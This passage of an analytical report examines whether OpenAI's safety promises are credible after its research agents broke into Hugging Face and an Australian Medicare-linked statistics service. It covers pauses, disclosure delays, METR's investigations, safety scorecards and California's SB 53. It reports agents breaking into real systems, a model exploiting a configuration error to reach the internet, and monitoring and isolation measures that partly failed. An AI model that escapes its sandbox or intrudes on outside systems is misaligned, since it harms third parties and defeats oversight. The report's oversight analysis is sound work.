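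A second pause, which OpenAI described in November, is probably the most useful evidence. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the error.

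In June, staff had received a similar warning and let the test continue. In September, they stopped everything for 11 days over what seems to have been a much smaller breach. This is the change in behaviour that OpenAI had promised, and it came in response to a real event. But it's a single episode that OpenAI chose to describe, and outsiders don't know how many other alerts its staff received that autumn or what they did about them. In September, the monitoring worked, but the isolation that OpenAI had spent August strengthening failed.

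### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In its November statement, OpenAI described the decision more mildly, as holding back a model that needed more time to meet its standards.

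Most of what OpenAI spent on GPT-6.1 Astra was gone whether or not it released the model, so cancelling the release cost it whatever the model would have earned. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it gave up about seven weeks of whatever advantage GPT-6.1 Astra had over GPT-6 Astra. That could be a lot of money in a market where customers switch to the best model, or very little if the improvement was small.

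Companies also drop products for ordinary reasons. Even a careless developer would shelve a model that was unreliable, expensive to run or barely better than its predecessor. It might then say that safety was the reason, especially if it needed good publicity. OpenAI needed good publicity in late September, four days after Australia's prime minister publicly criticised it over another breach.

This ambiguity makes a cancellation weaker evidence of reliability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose again that 40 of 100 developers are reliable, and that 30% of the reliable ones and 10% of the others would cancel a finished model because it was unsafe. An outsider who heard of such a cancellation would raise their estimate of the probability that the developer is reliable from 40% to 67%. If a further 20% of each group would cancel a model for commercial reasons and call it a safety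 decision, the estimate would rise only to 53%.

OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the bar the model failed, the model's results, and how it compared with GPT-6 Astra on the tasks customers pay for. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, and developers usually give in to commercial pressure in such cases. If the model was also clearly better at those tasks and failed only on safety, cancelling it would have been expensive, and the decision would be quite strong evidence that OpenAI's correction is credible.

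Whether the cancellation was a sacrifice or quality control matters less for predicting OpenAI's behaviour than it first seems. If OpenAI now treats unsafe behaviour as a defect like any other and routinely refuses to ship models with it, outsiders should be pleased, even if no single refusal sacrifices much. It would also be the first visible sign that the company is keeping its 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour. But one cancellation can't establish a routine, or show what OpenAI would do if it had no successor nearly ready and a rival had just taken the lead.

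### The 84 days before Australia heard

While OpenAI was publishing its reports about Hugging Face, it knew about another intrusion that it hadn't reported to the victim. On 18 June an agent looking for figures on how much Australia spends on medicines had broken into a government statistics service connected with Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

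OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long, and the Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), confirms a delay of nearly three months. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) divides the delay into the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the intrusion, on 11 August, and another 30 to report it.

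The first part is a monitoring failure, which OpenAI has admitted in general terms and says it has corrected. The second part is more damaging, because by then OpenAI knew. It had promised on 28 July to keep notifying the owners of affected services. During those 30 days it also announced its pauses, published its account of the warnings it had missed, restarted its largest run and released GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who judged the company's new openness by those publications lacked a fact that OpenAI had.

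OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch. The explanation is plausible for a company sorting through months of its agents' old activity. But in July, OpenAI published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face intrusion a day after identifying its agents, before its investigation was complete.

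The public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, whereas nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the intrusion there. The attack on Hugging Face was also much larger and needed a faster response, so the difference in OpenAI's responses doesn't prove that it discloses quickly only when it expects exposure. But the Australian case is the best available test of how OpenAI behaves when it alone knows about a lapse, and OpenAI handled it poorly.

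OpenAI made its report in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. The agency was also slow, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading the message. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short".

OpenAI has since disclosed incidents somewhat more regularly. On 16 September it disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This was six days after the email but before Albanese's public complaint.

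### "Rogue agents" and the people who ran them

Nguyen and colleagues object to how companies, journalists and even investigators talk about such incidents, because calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" makes the story about a machine that did something nobody wanted. They prefer to describe the attack as a conventional failure of operational safeguards, for which managers are responsible. People at OpenAI decided to loosen the rules for certain tests, to let the test continue after the June alert, and to resume in July after finding a serious compromise. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the day OpenAI found the last model still running.

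Their concern has some support, since DiFonzo, Alongi and Wiele found that blaming a third party can win forgiveness without any repair. An AI agent is an unusually convenient third party to blame because it can't object, and the company that built it can present itself as another victim. OpenAI's main expression of regret on 26 August fits this pattern, because it said that "the behavior of our models" had fallen well short of where the company wanted to be.

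But OpenAI didn't hide the human decisions. The dates that Nguyen and colleagues use come largely from the company's own report, and in the accompanying post OpenAI admitted "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". It didn't explain who made the decisions or why. OpenAI said that signals should have triggered a response, but not whether the staff on call misunderstood the alert, lacked the authority to stop the test or thought they would lose too much by stopping. The first would be a competence failure and the last an integrity failure, and they call for different repairs.

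The word "misaligned" also describes a real problem. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and better management alone wouldn't explain why they did it or stop later models from trying. Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had broken into real systems during testing, which suggests that several developers share the problem. A good correction has to address both the models and the people supervising them. OpenAI's promises cover both, including clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

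Nguyen and colleagues' argument changes which promises deserve most attention from outsiders. A company can report that its new model behaves far better in tests, as OpenAI did with Astra, without having changed how its managers respond to a warning. The September pause is some evidence that OpenAI's managers now respond differently, but the company hasn't shown publicly that it reviewed the June and July decisions with the people who made them.

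### What became of the promises

OpenAI gave its fullest description of the new system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its models without live internet access, and a model that gets online anyway triggers an alert and an automatic pause. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room fails. Models must pass one safety review before employees use them and another before the public does, and outside parties test the most capable ones. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated systems were impossible to breach.

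The table sets these and the earlier promises against what is known of them.

| Promise | What it cost OpenAI | Who could confirm it | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical report (July) | Staff time, embarrassment and legal risk | Anyone | Published on 26 August |
| Keep notifying owners of affected services (28 July) | Little money, some embarrassment | The owners | Australia heard 30 days after OpenAI found that intrusion |
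| Pause work on Astra that fell short of new security rules (7 August) | Delay, with no figure | Only OpenAI | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| Hold the largest training run until it had more evidence of alignment (18 August) | Delay, with no figure | Only OpenAI | Restarted on 28 August |
| Monitor stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests (18 August) | About 20% extra computing power on the monitored work | Only OpenAI | OpenAI says monitors caught a model in September |
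| Pause activity after the most serious alerts unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes (18 August) | Interrupted research | Only OpenAI | The September pause is consistent with it |
| Rewrite the Preparedness Framework (18 August) | Little, unless the new rules are strict | Anyone, once it is public | OpenAI was still drafting rules for training in late September |
| Involve outside organisations and share more (18 August) | Some control over what the public learns | Those organisations | Outside testing and more disclosures, but also a dispute over fired staff |
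| Stop a research model within 35 seconds (18 November) | Unknown | An auditor with access | Only OpenAI's word so far |
| Let employees flag incidents for public disclosure (18 November) | Possible embarrassment | Current and former employees | Too early to judge |

Monitoring, an instalment cost in signalling terms, is the largest of these costs that OpenAI has quantified. The 20% figure is an overhead on the work being monitored, not a share of OpenAI's total computing power, so it differs from the figure in the broken computing pledge of 2023. Nothing prevents OpenAI from quietly reducing the monitoring if it proves expensive or slows down research, and only its own staff would notice.

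OpenAI could use its Preparedness Framework to bind itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, the kind of detailed argument required in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", and says OpenAI is still working on a framework for these practices. The August restart came before any such rule. If the finished framework specifies what evidence a run needs, outsiders will be able to check the next restart against it. If it leaves the amount of evidence to OpenAI's judgement, it will describe the company's practice more clearly, but OpenAI will be able to abandon that practice as easily as before.

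OpenAI also makes the final decision on disclosure. When employees and managers disagree about whether to publish an incident, the question goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. After the Australian delay, the disclosure promise needed outside oversight more than any of the others.

Employees may also be less willing to press such disagreements than they were in the summer. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and would weaken "third-party accountability". They have an obvious interest in the dispute, and OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns.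 Still, a reporting process works only if people believe they can use it safely, and the firings came only weeks after OpenAI introduced one.

By December, OpenAI was proposing that it and its competitors agree on limits to how capable their models may become before each developer has shown that its safeguards work, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind. It left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would show that its safeguards work.

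The proposal is sensible, and a common rule with outside checks would solve most of the problems with a pause that one company designs for itself. But the proposal also gives OpenAI a reason to pause less if no other company joins. Anthropic used much the same argument in February to explain why it would no longer promise to stop on its own.

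## What scorecards, outside investigations and audits can confirm

For most of the promises OpenAI made after the Hugging Face intrusion, only OpenAI knows whether it has kept them. Outsiders can check a developer's promises without permission by scoring what it has published, but they need permission to check inside the company.

### Scoring companies from public documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find dangers. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 76% of cases. The whole team settled the rest.

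The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself, so a zero could mean that it broke a promise or that it kept one without documenting it. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke nearly half their promises. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, whether they helped a company or hurt it. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe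 how it guards its model weights.

This rule can matter a lot. Suppose public documents show that a company has met 15 of the 30 indicators and failed three, and there is no public evidence about the other 12.

| How the scorer treats the 12 unknowns | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Leaves them out | 15 of 18, or 83% |
| As successes | 27 of 30, or 90% |

The company's true record could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Suppose it responds to criticism by publishing evidence of six practices it already followed. Under the rule Wang and colleagues used, its score rises to 70%, although its conduct hasn't changed. If it had instead started six overdue practices and published nothing about them, its score would have stayed at 50%. A higher score after a correction is therefore good evidence that a company is disclosing more, but much weaker evidence that it is behaving better.

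Treating missing evidence as failure is still sensible, because it gives companies a reason to publish. If scorers left out the unknowns, the company in the example could raise its score from 83% to 100% by hiding its three failures.

The scoring was also sometimes generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a good step even if the company did something that undermined it. For example, OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved its Superalignment team.

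A high score also did not prevent the next lapse. Google ranked third on evidence up to December 2024, and three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. This is only one case, but a scorecard based on published documents should be good at predicting lapses in public reporting.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. This would suit corrections too. A developer that apologises in May could promise an itemised account by November, and anyone could check whether it published one.

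### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more ground and relies more on judgement. In the July 2026 edition, a panel of reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. The institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute based its 2025 grades on public documents and each company's survey answers, so a company could supply information that it hadn't published elsewhere.

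The Future of Life Institute's (2026) most relevant finding for judging corrections is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

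But Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in both the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions, although it had withdrawn its pause commitment in between. It may have improved elsewhere, or the reviewers may never have given the old commitment much credit. An overall grade combines so many things that a company can drop a major promise without getting a lower grade. Readers who want to know whether a company has repaired a particular fault need the score for that fault, if there is one.

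OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* attributes this to the company's wide range of evaluations and its participation in outside testing. Axios covered the index on 7 July, and on 11 July OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations. The index's reviewers couldn't have known how OpenAI isolated its tests from the internet. As eWeek points out, a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave.

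The institute also campaigns for regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the 2025 results showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards. Low grades support that position, so readers have some reason to be cautious about how harshly the panel marks. But they can check what the panel says about the pause pledges by comparing the old and new versions of each company's framework.

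Commitment trackers avoid the problem of grading because they record only what companies have published and when. METR's list of safety policies, for example, makes it much easier to notice that a company has revised its framework or never produced one. Trackers work well for catching late documents and unannounced rewording, but they can't show whether staff follow the documents, so they would not have detected the shortage of chips on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

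### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

Outsiders usually need an invitation to learn what happens inside a company. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. They received more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too many for three people to read, so they left much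 of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

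METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated, or the repairs it planned. OpenAI's first internal warning, on 26 May, came a month before the period that METR could examine. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the claims in it. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI carried out its correction.

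One critic complained that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted OpenAI to allow, or lawmakers to require, the access and editorial freedom that air-accident investigators have. METR, by contrast, called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and considered the exercise an excellent precedent.

Both were partly right. A company that wanted to hide what its agents had done would be unlikely to have invited the investigators back to give them more data. But OpenAI decided which questions they could ask, and few of those were about its managers' decisions.

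Although METR refused payment, it also admitted to being under pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says these considerations affected some of its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission to come back will face the same pressure.

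### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had far more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

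METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can check only part of this reasoning. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up.

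That reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and perhaps dangerous to spread. It is also convenient, because outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted detail is dangerous or just embarrassing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

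But Anthropic didn't control the conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than the public usually learns about a company's private evidence.

The access was most useful for checking Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative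 than "less than two".

METR therefore thought the public report understated the acceleration, although it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. Someone scoring Anthropic from public documents would have found nothing wrong with it, because only a reader of both versions could see how much doubt Anthropic had left out.

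People who hadn't seen the private evidence could also use the published conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with the threshold in Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later. It had already told investors that this might happen soon, so the timing doesn't prove that outside scrutiny forced the announcement.

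### How the terms differ

METR has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on several other occasions, often on weaker terms. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments testing whether criminals could retrain one of its freely downloadable models to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set guidelines on which kinds were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the published text.

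In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication.

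| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's retraining experiments, October 2025 | OpenAI's methods and results | Approval before publication |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Over 1,000 transcripts, six days on site | Redaction of non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly scores and answers from Anthropic, plus some tests of METR's own | Review and editing, with METR's final agreement |
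| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

Scorecards, outside investigations and audits could all be called "independent", so an outsider has to read a review's terms before deciding how much it adds to the company's own account.

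A company's power to veto a review does more damage than its power to redact one, even if it never uses the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them. But if companies can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones they allowed and can't tell how many were blocked. Redaction leaves a visible gap, particularly when the reviewer is free to say how much the missing evidence mattered.

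The choice of reviewer can have a similar effect. In each of these cases the developer had to agree to METR's review, and one that expected trouble could have chosen a more lenient reviewer or none. METR's history of disagreeing with developers is some protection. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and imprecise questions. Anthropic has since kept inviting METR back, which is better evidence of openness than choosing a reviewer that had always approved.

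A reviewer's access determines what kind of mistake they can find. Someone who sees only a company's report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusion. A reviewer must be able to choose which records to examine and which staff to question to find out whether the company left something out. METR found the gap between the public and private August reports because it had both reports and the data behind them.

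The scope of an outside review may matter most when judging a correction. Even excellent access to an accident's records won't show whether the company fixed the cause if the repair is outside that scope, as it was at OpenAI.

An evaluator can depend on a company for data as well as money, though financial dependence is easier to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that refuses payment meets part of that standard, but it still depends on the company if it can't work without the company's data, as METR has acknowledged. Public funding and a legal right of access would reduce both kinds of dependence.

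Finally, a reviewer has to check more than once. Suppose a developer promises constant monitoring of its models, then switches it off for three months of the year to save computing power. A single surprise visit on a random day has a one in four chance of falling in that period, while visits every three months would catch it. Visits announced well in advance might never catch it, because the developer could turn the monitoring back on first. An auditor with reliable logs for the whole year might need only one visit, so good access can partly make up for infrequent checks.

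Anthropic has started to improve its terms. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms from theirs. Anthropic's commitment would be stronger if the company also said what happens when it refuses an evaluator's request.

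### Models for a better check

After the Hugging Face investigation, METR proposed standards for investigating the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, developers would retrain models without particular parts of the training data to see whether the bad behaviour went away.

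These powers would help outsiders judge a repair by letting them find out what needs repairing. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because something in their training had rewarded cheating, better isolation might contain the next attack without making the models less likely to try one. METR couldn't settle whether training had rewarded cheating during its six days at OpenAI, because earlier incidents in training were out of scope.

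AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a reader tell a light review from a deep one without reading the audit's detailed terms. A level alone wouldn't show why an accident happened, so assurance levels would work best alongside METR's proposals.

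Air-accident investigation combines deep access with legal power. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and testimony. Manufacturers and airlines contribute their expertise, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes its findings. It can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it keeps a public record of how regulators and companies respond, so people can look up years later whether anyone acted on them. AI most clearly lacks this kind of follow-up, since no outside body has a duty to check OpenAI's promises from August 2026.

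Outside investigations of AI companies would need much the same system to work as well, and creating one would take legislation. Mowshowitz supports a more immediate suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the pace of its research. A subpoena might reveal the redacted information once, but it wouldn't create an investigator with the expertise to interpret the evidence or a reason to investigate again.

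In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company can train a model to do well on the tests without making it trustworthy, and an auditor who only repeats the tests would miss this. AI auditors have very little engineering knowledge to draw on, unlike aircraft accident investigators, who have a century of it.

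Her objection is strong against promises such as OpenAI's commitment to gather "more evidence of alignment" before it resumed training, but much weaker against promises about procedure. An auditor can find out whether monitoring was running on a given day, who approved a restart, or how long it took to notify the Australian government without a science of alignment. Many corrections consist mainly of procedural promises, so auditors could start with those while researchers work on the harder questions.

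### A ladder of checks

These forms of evidence make a rough ladder, with the company's own word at the bottom.

| Check | What it can confirm about a correction | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company promised, and when | Whether the company has done anything |
| Published document or visible change | That the repair exists, and what outsiders can see of it | Whether staff follow it inside the company |
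| Scorecard or tracker | Whether disclosure has improved and how it compares with other companies' | Good or bad conduct that nobody has documented |
| Review of material the company selected | Whether that material supports the company's conclusion | What the company left out |
| Investigation with inside access | What happened, within the agreed dates and scope | Repairs that were out of scope |
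| Independent audit of the repair | Whether the repair was in place and working at the time | Whether the company keeps it up |
| Repeated independent audit | Whether the repair has lasted | What the company would do under a pressure it hasn't yet faced |

More rigorous checks aren't always worth the extra effort. When the lapse is a missing document, as with Google's safety report, publishing it is enough to confirm most of the correction, and an audit would add little except on whether the tests it describes were sound. But a published document confirms almost nothing about whether a company has kept a promise to change how its staff behave.

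OpenAI's own statements are still the only evidence for its promises about monitoring and stopping its models, even though METR and Redwood spent six days on site. Outsiders can see that xAI has published Grok's prompts, but they have only its word that it will review changes to them. Anthropic's risk reports have had the most outside checking, because METR has reviewed the company's reasoning about automated research twice and examined the underlying data once. But METR was mainly checking how Anthropic described its risks, not whether it had kept its safeguards running.

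No developer has yet published an independent audit of a repair it promised after a lapse. OpenAI's claim that it can stop a research model within 35 seconds would be a good first claim to test. An auditor could pick a job without warning, order a halt and time it, then repeat the test a few months later.

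## When a commitment has legal force

No official can fine a company simply for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. But since January 2026 California has been able to penalise the largest AI developers for breaking safety rules they wrote themselves, and OpenAI has made separate promises to two state attorneys general. In signalling terms, both arrangements tie a company's hands by raising the penalty for a later breach. How much credibility they add to a promise depends on the likely penalty and on how much the company promised.

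### How SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. But the legislature left the thresholds to the companies, so a developer can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it.

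A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

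These rules would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. Under SB 53, Google could not say that its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no deadline, because the report is due when outsiders can use the model, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI could not exempt GPT-4.1 by pointing to its better models, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Developers rarely publish that figure, though, so outsiders may still have to guess. A developer now also breaks the law if it makes a material change to its framework and doesn't publish the change within 30 days.

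Other disputes would continue largely unchanged. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it chooses how to determine what counts as substantial and only has to describe its method in its framework. Whether Google's Deep Think upgrade required a new report would probably have depended on Google's own test.

The rules on reporting accidents are narrow. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which usually means that somebody has died or been injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The public can't read the developers' reports. From January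 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals.

SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Outside research groups aren't on that list. The three safety researchers that OpenAI fired were accused of sharing confidential information with such a group, so this protection would be of limited use to someone in their position.

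People disagree about whether anyone can verify compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and has the power to check their claims. It adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

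ARI's description is closer to the bill's text, which gives no agency routine power to inspect developers. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but according to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed that requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Carnegie report itself urges California to build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

### What a million-dollar penalty can deter

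Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*.

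An example with invented figures shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on computing power for a model and can earn an extra $50 million by releasing it a month early, without finishing an assessment that its framework requires. There is a 20% chance that the attorney general finds out, sues and wins the maximum penalty.

| Penalty rule | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 20% chance |
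|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| SB 53, ten violations | $10 million | $2 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $20 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | $60 million |

Only the last penalty makes the early release a bad bet. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove more than 250 violations for the penalties to have the same effect.

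Better enforcement of SB 53 would hardly help. Even certain enforcement would raise the expected penalty for one violation by only $800,000, which is trivial compared with $50 million. Under the SB 1047 rule, raising the chance of enforcement from 20% to 60% would deter even a first violation. Audits and large penalties therefore work best together, and California gave up both.

The calculation leaves out other ways a lawsuit can hurt a company. Defending one takes up executives' time and may force the company to hand over embarrassing records, and losing one could put off customers who need a supplier they can trust. This harm may well exceed the penalty.

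A small penalty can also be enough when breaking the promise saves little. A developer that has already tested its model might save a few days' work by not publishing the results, and an expected penalty of $200,000 would make that a poor decision. SB 53 therefore makes a promise to publish a report somewhat more credible, but does very little for a promise to delay a profitable model. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment suggests that promises that are expensive to keep most need support.

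### The missing risk tiers

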